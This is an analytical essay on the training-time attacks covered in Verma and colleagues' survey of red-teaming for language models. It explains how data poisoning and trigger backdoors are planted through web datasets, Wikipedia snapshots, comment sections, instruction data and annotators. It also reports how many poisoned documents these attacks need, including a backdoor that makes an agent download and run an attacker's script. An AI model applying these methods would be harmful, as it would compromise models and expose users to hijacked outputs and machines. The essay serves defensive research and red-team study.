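# Training-time attacks in Apurv Verma's survey of red-teaming for large language models: data poisoning and backdoors

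## What the survey counts as a training attack, and what access it assumes

Training-time attacks corrupt a large language model while its developers are building it or when someone later retrains it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the open web. Anyone who can alter that text or interfere with the learning process may be able to change how the finished model behaves. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces such attacks on neural networks to a 2017 experiment in which researchers taught an image classifier to misread stop signs by digitally adding stickers to the signs in its training pictures.

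*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna et al., 2024) surveys training-time attacks together with other known attacks on language models. Apurv Verma wrote it with nine co-authors, and the group's affiliations are Bloomberg, Harvard University and the New Jersey Institute of Technology. It appeared as a preprint in July 2024 and, in revised form, in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in May 2025. The survey is for people who run red-teaming exercises, in which one team plays the attacker so that the defenders learn of weaknesses before real attackers exploit them. It starts from a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can reach, and sorts attacks by the access each one needs. Earlier surveys mostly sorted attacks by the harm they cause or the technique they use.

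### How a model learns, and how poison gets in

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each piece of text in a very large, mostly web-scraped dataset from what came before it. The model's weights, w, are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the loss, L(w), measures how badly it predicts the training text. In each training step, the forward pass runs text through the model and computes the loss. The backward pass then computes the gradient ∇L(w), which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss. The training program replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where η is a small step size, and repeats the process with new text.

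A pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant until developers train it further, a stage called post-training. In instruction tuning, they train it on example requests with good answers. In preference tuning, people judge which of two answers is better. Often a second model, the reward model, learns to imitate those judgements, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Customers may later train the finished model on their own material, such as legal documents, which is what people usually mean by fine-tuning. It is harmful fine-tuning when it weakens the model's refusals, whether or not anyone intended it.

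Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. If the attacker controls a share ρ of the training examples, called the poisoning rate, the loss becomes roughly (1 − ρ) times the loss on the clean examples plus ρ times the loss on the poisoned ones, and the gradient shifts accordingly. The poisoning rate depends on the size of the collection as well as the number of poisoned documents, so a hundred poisoned documents are 0.1% of a collection of 100,000 but 0.0001% of a collection of 100 million.

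A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or pattern, called the trigger. Suppose a pear grower publishes hundreds of web pages that answer every question about an imaginary village by recommending pear cake. A model trained on those pages might recommend pear cake whenever a user names the village and behave normally otherwise. The pages are the poison, the village's name is the trigger, and the link between the name and the cake is the backdoor. If the pages instead made the model more likely to recommend pears in every conversation, that would be data poisoning without a backdoor. The distinction matters to testers because, as Souly and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, typical evaluations can miss a backdoor when they don't contain its trigger, and they rarely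 do.

### Five levels of access

Verma and colleagues arrange the entry points to a language model from the widest to the narrowest:

1. **Application input.** Anyone who can type into a chatbot has this. Jailbreaks, prompts that talk a model out of its safety training, start here.
2. **The programming interface.** A developer who calls the model directly can also adjust its settings, exploit stored embeddings (numerical representations of text), or practise on a similar "proxy" model.
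3. **In-context data.** Many applications feed the model web pages, search results or database entries while it works. An attacker who writes to one of those sources can slip instructions into it. The survey's name for this is an infusion attack.
4. **Model internals.** The attacker holds the weights, and can therefore read and change the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer.
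5. **The training process.** The attacker can reach the training data, the training algorithm, or both.

At the fifth level, an attacker may inject, modify or delete training data, or tamper with the learning algorithm. The attacker may target confidentiality, integrity, availability or privacy, a set of goals taken from computer security. A backdoor is mainly an attack on integrity, since it makes the model produce wrong or harmful output on demand. Training attacks can serve the other goals too. Poisoned data can degrade a model until it is useless, and one study in the survey describes tampering with a model's weights to expose the private data that a customer later uses to fine-tune it. Attackers range from hobbyists and ordinary users to a developer's own red team and states. Verma and colleagues give poisoning datasets "at web scale" as an example of what a hostile state might try.

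Many attacks have a planning phase and an execution phase, and the survey classifies each attack by the highest level of access that either phase requires. The pear grower's customers trigger the backdoor by typing the village's name, which requires only level-one access, but planting it required influence over training data, which is level five. The attack therefore counts as a training attack. This is sensible because a defender who looked only at the execution phase would see a harmless prompt and look for the fault in the wrong place.

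Attacks at levels four and five may both involve the weights, so Verma and colleagues distinguish them by the computation they alter. An inference attack alters only the forward pass, for example by adding chosen numbers to the activations while the model answers. It suits an attacker who has the weights but lacks the computing power to retrain the model. A training attack alters both the forward and the backward pass.

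### What the revision changed

In the 2024 version of the survey, Verma and colleagues define a training attacker as someone with the model weights, the training procedure and enough computing power to tune the model. They divide the attacks into backdoors, "alignment erasure" and gradient-based attacks, and report finding no literature on backdoors at the pretraining stage. The 2025 version adds pretraining attacks and replaces the three classes with two. Data-centric attacks work through the data alone and need no direct access to the model. Model-centric attacks need access to the model's weights and internals, which the 2025 version calls transparent access and the 2024 version calls white-box access.

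| Attack | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pretraining data | No studies found | Data-centric |
| Poisoned instruction or preference data | Backdoor attack | Data-centric |
| Fine-tuning that weakens refusals | Alignment erasure | Data-centric |
| Tampered weights or add-on modules | Backdoor attack | Model-centric |
| Prompt search using the model's gradients | Gradient-based attack | Model-centric |

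The new division is an improvement and brings the survey close to a distinction drawn by Fendley and colleagues, who observe that "poisoning" has two meanings in the literature. In data poisoning, the attacker supplies data and the victim does the training. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the training and hands over a finished model. Asking who runs the training is easier than applying the survey's line between forward and backward passes. The pear grower, for example, never touches the backward pass, which the developer runs unmodified on text the grower wrote.

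The revision is incomplete, though. The 2025 definition of a data-centric attack, in which the attacker alters the training process to embed triggers, repeats the old definition of a backdoor almost word for word. But the survey lists harmful fine-tuning as a data-centric attack, even though a model that has lost its refusals answers harmful requests from anyone, without a trigger. The label "data-centric" also doesn't fit some of the fine-tuning studies in that group well, because they work on open models whose weights the attacker has downloaded.

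*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies fine-tuning differently from the survey. It lists control of training data and control of the model as separate capabilities, and counts both open weights and public fine-tuning services as control of the model. The survey's label describes what the attacker handles, since a customer of a fine-tuning service supplies only data and never sees the weights. But the taxonomy's choice makes sense too, because that customer also decides that a finished model will be trained further, and on what, which is far more control than someone who only publishes a web page has.

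### Does a training attacker need the weights?

The larger problem is that Verma and colleagues still write, in the revised survey's description of the attack surface, that training attacks require transparent access to the model and the training data. They infer that insiders or state-level actors are the most likely attackers. This contradicts their own definition of data-centric attacks a few pages later, and it fits badly with the 2025 version's example of poisoning a public web page.

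The studies themselves mostly assume a much weaker attacker. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) tabulates the access that published attacks assume. Of the twelve works it lists under pretraining, instruction tuning and preference tuning, ten assume the attacker has access to part of the data but not to the model. These ten include the main studies of poisoned instructions and poisoned human feedback that the survey relies on.

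*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent and even narrower threat model. The attacker can only place documents in the pretraining data, up to 0.1% of the total, and does not know the model's architecture, the rest of the data, the training settings or how the developer will deploy the model. The only other assumption is that the documents land at random positions in the dataset. Either a state or a person with a website could be in this position.

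Someone who edits a web page to poison training data may have exactly the same access to that page as the infusion attacker at level three. The difference is that the model reads the page during training in the first case and while answering a question in the second. The overview figure in the survey's 2025 version reflects this overlap, perhaps unintentionally, by listing the same study of web-scale poisoning under both infusion attacks and pretraining attacks. The five levels describe where in a model's life an attack enters, and they do not get steadily harder to reach. For the fifth level, the point of entry is a poor guide to who could carry out the attack.

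Verma and colleagues also name human annotators, who write and judge training examples, as a possible entry point, but note that their figure of entry points leaves them out. A defender who relied on the figure alone would overlook them. An annotator is a kind of insider, but one without access to weights or training code. Rando and Tramèr (2023) used this role for their attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tampering only with the annotations.

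The survey is also inconsistent about attacks on activations and on the tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a model processes. Its description of the attack surface divides training attacks into "offline" attacks, which poison data or alter the training algorithm, and "online" attacks, which manipulate activations or corrupt the tokenizer. Its later catalogue of attacks lists both online attacks under inference. The later placement fits the survey's own criterion better, because changing activations or tokenization while a model answers does not affect the backward pass.

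### Prompt searches that train nothing

Some attacks in the survey's training category leave the model unchanged. In the survey's main example, *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024) searched automatically for prompts that make a model produce unsafe text. They represented a prompt of six tokens (words or pieces of words) as probabilities over the whole vocabulary, ran it through a language model, and used a safety classifier to score the response. They then backpropagated the score through the classifier and the model to the prompt. Choosing a token is a discrete step with no usable gradient, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation.

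This search holds the weights w fixed and changes the text x, moving it in the direction that lowers the classifier's estimate that the response is safe. Training does the reverse, changing w while x stays fixed. The search uses a backward pass, which may be why the survey groups it with training-time attacks. Verma and colleagues justify the placement by their classification rule, since planning the attack requires access to the weights, even though anyone can then execute it by pasting in the prompt. But access to the weights defines level four. The attacker doesn't need to reach the training data or alter the model, so by the rule as stated the attack belongs with the other attacks on model internals.

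The 2024 version mentions a computing budget as a requirement for gradient-based attacks, but this does not clearly justify the classification either. Wichers and colleagues worked with a two-billion-parameter model and report three to five minutes per trial on a small group of Google's TPU chips. They ran about 500 to 1,000 trials per method to find good settings, or about 25 to 83 hours. That is a significant amount of computation, and a larger model would need more, but it is small compared with pretraining.

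They compared their gradient-based prompts with prompts from a reinforcement learning method, which uses only the safety score and learns by trial and error. The results show why access to the weights deserves its own level. A separate, larger classifier evaluated 200 prompts from each method. When it evaluated prompt and response together, 86% of the prompts from the best gradient variant, which penalized prompts that looked unlike natural language, were unique and successful, against 11% for reinforcement learning. The plain gradient version reached 33%. On the stricter measure, where the classifier evaluated only the response, the best variant still reached 62%, but the plain version fell to 12%, level with reinforcement learning, presumably because many of its prompts had triggered the classifier without producing unsafe responses.

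Reinforcement learning of this kind should not be in the category. Verma and colleagues place two such studies beside the gradient method, but neither requires access to the target's weights. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained one model to write questions that provoke offensive replies from another, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. They state that they do not assume white-box access to the target, and their training changed only the weights of the model that wrote the questions. The chatbot gave offensive replies to more than 40% of the questions from the most aggressive setting, compared with 3.7% of those from an untrained question writer. The method of Deng and colleagues (2022), in *RLPrompt*, also treats the target as a black box, which they present as an advantage for models available only through a programming interface.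 Elsewhere, the 2024 version of the survey correctly describes the work of Perez and colleagues as an attack through the interface, which is level two under the filing rule.

The boundary between direct and model-centric attacks also depends on something other than access. The survey places Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a well-known search algorithm, among the direct attacks at level two because its inventors tuned prompts on open proxy models and showed that the prompts also worked on closed commercial ones. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm would count as a model-centric attack if someone ran it on the target itself, which follows from the access rule. But they also classify methods as model-centric because their inventors did not test for transfer, and the lack of a test doesn't show that an attacker needs the target's weights.

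### What the scheme is good for

Sorting attacks by entry point is still useful because it shows an engineer where to intervene. A policymaker may learn from a list of harms that a model can produce dangerous advice, but the list doesn't show where the fault entered. If it entered with the pretraining data, the engineer should look at how sources are chosen and filtered. If it entered through a fine-tuning service, the provider should check what customers upload and test the resulting model. If someone is suspected of tampering with the weights, the files should be verified. The filing rule directs attention to the earliest point at which a defender could have stopped the attack, and Verma and colleagues are right that most red-teaming focuses on prompts and neglects everything upstream.

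The assumption that these attacks require privileged access is also better supported for some stages of training than for others. He et al. argue that researchers too often assume an attacker can access training data. They cite Meta's Llama models, whose developers applied safety filters, text cleaning and quality filters to web text before pretraining, and supervised the production of the post-training data themselves. Hu et al. partly agree, although they have reason to stress the danger. They treat post-training data as usually private and safe, so they limit their attacker to pretraining. Filtering web text is weaker protection than keeping data private, because an attacker can write pages that look like any others but has no obvious way to add to a dataset that a company writes in-house.

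Post-training data is often not entirely in-house, however. Souly and colleagues point out that developers also gather fine-tuning data from external contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, and some instruction datasets are public collections that outsiders contribute to. The survey's picture of an insider is therefore plausible for post-training, so long as "insider" includes a temporary worker who writes or grades examples and has never seen the model's weights.

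## Poisoning the pretraining data

In 2025, Verma and colleagues added a class of pretraining attacks to their survey, based on two papers. The older, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), examines how an attacker could get material into a training dataset. It had been public for seventeen months when the first version of the survey reported no literature on pretraining attacks. Carlini and colleagues trained no text-generating model, which may be why that version didn't count their work. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) did so in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, published in October 2024, for which they trained language models from scratch on poisoned text.

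### Getting text into a dataset

Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed that the attacker could alter the training data and studied the consequences. Carlini and colleagues examined that assumption and found two weaknesses in how people publish web datasets.

Some datasets are published as lists of web addresses, often with captions, because distributing copies of the items would be expensive or raise copyright and privacy problems. Everyone who wants the dataset downloads the items from those addresses, and a page can change between the day the curator looked at it and the day a developer downloads it. In particular, domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys one can serve anything from the old addresses. The paper calls this attack split-view poisoning. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of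 several hundred million captioned images.

The researchers bought some of these domains, served nothing from them, and over six months counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. In a test on a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, made a newly trained image model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time, although the attacker could not change the captions.

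The remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, of each item so that people who download the dataset can reject any item that has changed. Six of the datasets now do this, but this also excludes items with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online and only 1.1 million matched the originals.

Other datasets are snapshots, such as those of Wikipedia, which matters more for language models. Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site and instead publishes a full copy twice a month. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time will rarely be in the copy. However, the copying takes nearly a day and goes through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker who knows roughly when it will reach an article can edit the article just beforehand, and the edit stays in the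 snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

They estimated that an attacker could, on average, place an edit within about an hour of the copying, and that about 32% of reversions take longer than an hour. An edit fails if it comes after the copying or if a volunteer reverts it first. They combined these two risks for every article, chose the best timing, and calculated that an attacker could modify 6.5% of English Wikipedia, a figure that later papers repeat.

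That figure is the share of edits that would survive if the attacker tried every article once, or roughly one success in fifteen attempts. The researchers acknowledge that anyone trying to edit the whole encyclopedia in a day would run into rate limits and blocked addresses. But they assumed one attempt per article, and a persistent attacker could try again. For ethical reasons, they made no edits themselves and inferred the reversion times from the public edit history. The estimate is best taken as evidence that a modest number of edits would get through. By their figures, holding each snapshot for a day before release and applying trusted moderators' corrections would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

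Verma and colleagues cite this paper again when they discuss infusion attacks, where they think a state actor is most likely to succeed. Carlini and colleagues assume almost the opposite, a "relatively unskilled, low-resource adversary" with no inside knowledge.

### Surviving the filters

Text on a web page has to get through collection and filtering before a model trains on it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much text gets through by one route, public comment sections. They took pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open pretraining datasets, replaced existing comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open dataset. They posted nothing on real sites.

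About 3.4% of the pages had comments. When they did, the inserted text survived the conversion from web code to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on an arbitrary page ends up in the dataset:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, 250 poisoned documents would take about 190,000 attempts, and Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million. Most of those attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comments. On pages with comments, about 4% of insertions survive, so an attacker would need to post roughly 6,300 comments. The true number is surely higher, because the simulation leaves out moderators and bot protection and starts from pages the crawler had already collected. Advertisements, the other route they examined,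 failed completely because Common Crawl saves a page before its advertisements load.

### What survives in a finished chatbot

Zhang and colleagues inserted poison directly into the pretraining data and tested whether its effects would survive later training. They trained five models, ranging from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which the attacker controlled 0.1%. They then turned the models into chatbots using only clean data, first by instruction tuning and then by direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference tuning that needs no separate reward model.

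They tried four attacks, each on its own set of models:

- **Denial of service.** The model produces gibberish when the trigger appears. After post-training, poisoned models did this for up to 100% of prompts, and without the trigger they were indistinguishable from clean ones.
- **Context extraction.** The trigger makes the model repeat its prompt, which may contain private instructions or data. Poisoned models above one billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack.
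- **Belief manipulation.** The model comes to prefer one product to another, or a false statement to a true one, for every user and without a trigger. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to two opposing answers, and found a consistent shift towards the attacker's choice.
- **Jailbreaking.** The trigger should make the model comply with harmful requests. Here post-training worked. Poisoned models gave no consistently higher share of unsafe answers than clean ones.

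Three of the four attacks persisted. The exception was the jailbreak attack, a backdoor that switches off refusals. Verma and colleagues report the persistence but leave out the exception, which is a serious omission in a guide for red teams because this is probably the backdoor they would most want to know about. The trigger still affected the jailbreak models, which often answered with incoherent text, and the researchers who ran the attacks suspect that their models were too weak to learn a coherent harmful reply. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, by contrast, backdoors survived safety training, but the experimenters had planted them by fine-tuning.

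"Persisted" also means only that the poisoned model differed measurably from a clean model after post-training, and the size of that difference varied. For belief manipulation, the difference may shrink as models grow. In a similar test by Graf and colleagues, poisoning 0.1% of tokens moved pretrained models of every size about 19 or 20 percentage points towards the attacker's preferred company. After clean instruction tuning, 7.4 points of that shift remained in the smallest model (65 million parameters) and 2.6 in the largest (1.3 billion).

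Zhang and colleagues then lowered the poisoning rate for denial of service, their strongest attack. The attack worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and still clearly persisted at 0.001%, or one million tokens out of 100 billion.

They argue that poisoning 0.1% of the data is realistic, because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, the open model whose code they used, and an attacker who could modify 6.5% of Wikipedia would control up to 0.27% of the whole. But reaching 6.5% requires an attempt on every article, and the estimate also depends on the dataset. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004%. Part of the difference may come from counting documents instead of the amount of text, but Wikipedia alone no longer looks like an easy way to reach 0.1%.

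### Rate or count

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly and colleagues found that, for the backdoors they tried, the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. If an attacker instead had to poison a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, larger models would require more poison because developers train them on more text, and this would help protect the largest models.

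The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each dataset and repeated every combination three times. The backdoor again made the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger. They measured its effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns text a low probability, and a rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text.

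The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents, where the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training, but failed with 100. Training the 13-billion-parameter model on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest model made almost no difference.

The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion, which makes the poisoning rate

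420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

At a rate of 0.1%, the attacker would have needed 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 such documents. The two ways of describing the threat give document counts that differ by a factor of more than 600, and the gap widens as the training data grows.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could explain why clean text doesn't dilute the poison. A second, simpler reason is probably that nobody else writes about the imaginary village in the pear grower's attack. Adding clean text therefore lowers the poisoning rate without teaching the model a different response to the village's name. If this is right, the result may not extend to attacks without a trigger. A grower who wanted the model to recommend pears in every conversation would be competing with everything else people have written about fruit.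 Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors, so their experiments don't show whether the result extends to these attacks.

They also tested a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original run. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. When they continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, and how quickly it did so depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread through the training batches. They compared only three such mixtures, so they did not draw a general rule.

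The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Without the trigger, the models still refused harmful requests, and their scores on standard tests barely changed.

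These are the largest experiments of their kind, and they give strong reason to measure poisoning by the number of documents rather than their share of the training data. But people have read more into the figure of 250 documents than the results support. It applies to a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, which is about the simplest behaviour to teach a model and among the least useful to an attacker. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during pretraining. The models are also small by current standards. In an appendix, the researchers report that their pretraining attacks did not survive post-training, so the 250 documents compromised a pretrained model, which few people use directly.

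That last result is hard to reconcile with the persistence of gibberish in the earlier study. The quantity of poison can't easily explain the discrepancy, since one million tokens and 420,000 are not far apart. The form of the poison might explain it, because Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs as conversations between a user and an assistant, which resemble what the finished chatbot will encounter.

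### From words to actions

Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining data could change the behaviour of an agent, meaning a language model that issues commands to a computer. The harmful behaviour was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so a single backdoor can serve many purposes.

The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, and added the poison after filtering. They then post-trained the models on clean data in three stages: instruction tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks whose results a program can check. The poison took one of two forms. Demonstrations were simulated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, much like the poison in the chatbot study. Declarations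 were ordinary technical documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact.

There were also two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might type in an ordinary request, so the attacker would not have to do anything after pretraining.

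When poisoned with declarations at a rate of 0.1%, the fully trained 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with the file-path trigger and 10.5% of those with the rare string. With demonstrations, the figures were 3.2% and 0%. The researchers suggest that clean post-training overwrites a learned pattern of conversation more easily than a learned "fact", which the model can apply in settings absent from the poisoned data. Post-training did little to weaken the strongest backdoor, whose success rate was 92.0% after the first stage.

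Clean models never issued the command. Poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger and matched clean models on tests of ability.

This measure makes the attack look more reliable than it is on a single try. If an agent has the same chance p of issuing the command on each try, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries is 1 − (1 − p)³², so a p of about 8% is enough to reach 92.7%. An 8% chance is still alarming for a command that takes over a user's machine, especially since an agent may encounter the trigger many times.

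Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, success rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%, although all three trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison. Lower poisoning rates were much less effective, but the researchers tested them only on the largest model, with the rare string and one training run per rate. Success fell from 20.0% in the comparison run at 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. They attribute the final increase to noise, and neither small figure is reliable. Because the dataset stayed the same size, the experiment can't show whether this kind of backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data.

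### How much an attacker needs

| Study and attack | Poisoned tokens | Share of pretraining data | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish | 1 million | 0.001% | Persisted |
| Zhang and colleagues, jailbreak | 100 million | 0.1% | No measurable loss of safety |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish, largest model | 420,000 | 0.00016% | No persistence shown |
| Hu and colleagues, agent command, file path | 100 million | 0.1% | 92.7% of prompts, in 32 tries |
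| Hu and colleagues, agent command, rare string | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% of prompts, in 32 tries |

The survey's description of a well-resourced attacker fits only part of this table. Verma and colleagues list "access to sufficient computational resources" among a training attacker's capabilities, but someone who poisons pretraining data needs almost no computing power, because the developer does the training. The researchers did need a great deal of computing power to test the poison beforehand. The attacker needs a large enough volume of poisoned data, and the amount depends on the goal.

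One determined person could plant a few hundred documents, but the strongest agent backdoor would take far more. If 2,500 documents make up 0.0005% of the data, the 0.1% needed for that backdoor is about half a million. At the 4% survival rate for comments, an attacker would have to post more than 12 million of them. A state could attempt that, and perhaps a commercial spam operation could too, but a hobbyist probably could not. Publishing the documents on one's own websites might be easier, though none of these studies measured how many would survive the filters.

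Carlini and colleagues also repeated their Wikipedia estimate for 35 other languages and found 22 easier to poison than English, with one estimate as high as 25.3%. Datasets in those languages tend to rely more on Wikipedia, and Graf and colleagues expect that an attacker could more easily write a large share of the online text in languages that have less of it.

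## Poisoning and tampering after pretraining

A web page planted in the pretraining data has to get through the filters, and its effect then has to survive post-training. An attacker who reaches the post-training data avoids most of these obstacles. The datasets are much smaller, and each example trains the model directly on how to respond to a request. The hard part is getting access, which requires different things at different stages.

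### Instruction tuning

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, studied an attacker who can add between 50 and 500 examples to a dataset that accepts public contributions, but who never sees the victim model's weights. The researchers trained models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on one such dataset, a public collection of tasks with written instructions.

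In their first attack, a trigger phrase was meant to make the model classify any text containing it as positive. The pear grower, for instance, might want every review that mentions the village to count as favourable, even a scathing one. They poisoned five of the ten training datasets and tested the models on thirteen classification tasks that were not in the training data. With 100 falsely labelled examples, the model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts containing the trigger. With 100 correctly labelled examples, which a human checker would probably accept, the rate was 55.6%, rising to 77.6% with 400.

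The researchers use a simple linear classifier to explain why false labels work better. When the classifier trains on an example labelled positive, it changes its weight for the trigger phrase in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability it already assigns to "positive". A glowing review has a p near 1, so it changes the weights very little. A scathing review labelled positive has a p near 0 and causes a large change, much of which goes to the trigger phrase because all the poisoned examples share it.

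Verma and colleagues correctly report that 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat an insulting phrase as praise, but they don't mention that the result depended on false labels, which a careful reader of the data could notice. The training set was also small, with about 500 examples from each of ten datasets, so the poisoned examples made up about 2% of it. Souly and colleagues later found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, which suggests that 100 might also work in a larger dataset, but the experiment Verma and colleagues cite didn't test that.

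A second attack made the trigger disrupt any task, such as translating or summarizing. Spreading the poison across more tasks made this attack more effective. When 756 poisoned examples all came from two tasks, the trigger lowered scores by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1-point drop it caused in a clean model. When the same number covered 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points. An attacker therefore has to contribute to many parts of a collection, which is harder to do unnoticed than adding many examples to one part.

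These experiments don't support a general rule about whether larger models are easier to poison. They were in the first attack, where the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as the smallest. Fendley and colleagues highlight this finding as worrying because the field keeps building larger models. In the second attack, however, the largest model lost 25.0 points and the smallest lost 36.9.

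Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, restricted the attacker further. Each training item consisted of an instruction, a text and a correct label, and the attacker could rewrite only the instruction, in as few as 1% of the items. If the rewritten instruction always accompanies the same label, the model learns to give that label whenever that instruction appears, whatever the text contains. On four classification datasets, the best rewriting method succeeded 95.4% of the time on average, compared with 46.0% for the best method that altered the texts. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed.

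The attack is hard to spot in the data because every label is correct. But it may be awkward to use, because the trigger is an instruction, which the person running the task normally writes. The attacker would need to supply the prompt or get others to copy it.

Verma and colleagues quote the conclusion that further training does not easily cure the poisoned models. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained a model poisoned on one dataset on each of the other three. The attack still succeeded in 74% to 100% of cases. They reported no significant decrease, which slightly overstates the result, because success fell from 99.3% to 78.9% in one combination. The backdoor clearly survived, but the additional training taught the model another classification task, so the test resembles a customer adapting a downloaded model more than a developer carrying out safety training.

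The survey omits a more encouraging result from the same study. The researchers also tried to poison two versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, one of which had already been through RLHF. Across three datasets, the attack succeeded in 83% to 97% of cases with the base version and 46% to 76% with the RLHF version. This shows that RLHF made the model harder to poison afterwards, but not that it removes an existing backdoor, which is what a developer would need if the poison arrived during instruction tuning.

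Both studies mainly measured classification, which is a small part of what a chatbot does, but the method can also affect the text a model generates. Xu and colleagues trained a smaller Llama 2 model to produce a chosen piece of toxic text, with success rates above 90%, and Fendley and colleagues describe other work that used instruction data to give a model a political bias.

### Preference tuning

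In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, the attacker is an annotator. Annotators are asked to write a prompt, read two answers from the model and mark the less harmful one. The attacker writes harmful requests that include a trigger and marks the more harmful answer instead. The attacker wants the finished model to comply with any harmful request containing the trigger and behave safely otherwise.

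The labels are first used to train the reward model, and this step is easy to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr poisoned a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. Without poisoning, a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer answer higher in about 73% of test pairs. With 0.5% of the data (212 comparisons) poisoned, the figure was 42.5% when the trigger was present, so the model favoured the harmful answer more often than not. With 5% poisoned, the figure fell to 28.2%. Accuracy without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the attack.

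The second step is reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them. The attacker's prompts appear again, but the attacker now neither writes nor grades the answers. The backdoor can spread only if the model happens to write a harmful answer to a prompt with the trigger and receives a high score for it. The training also penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. In simplified form, it maximizes

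r − βD,

where r is the reward model's score, D measures how far the model has moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A slight preference for harmful answers in the reward model may therefore be too weak to change the language model. More poisoned data helps the attacker in two ways, by making the reward model more confident and by giving the language model more chances to earn a reward for a harmful answer.

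In models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor appeared once the attacker had poisoned 5% of the data, or about 2,100 comparisons. Verma and colleagues correctly report that the attack needs about this share to survive both steps. They leave out that a tenth as much poisoned data is enough to backdoor the reward model. They also omit that Rando and Tramèr call the higher share "likely impractical" and describe RLHF as surprisingly robust.

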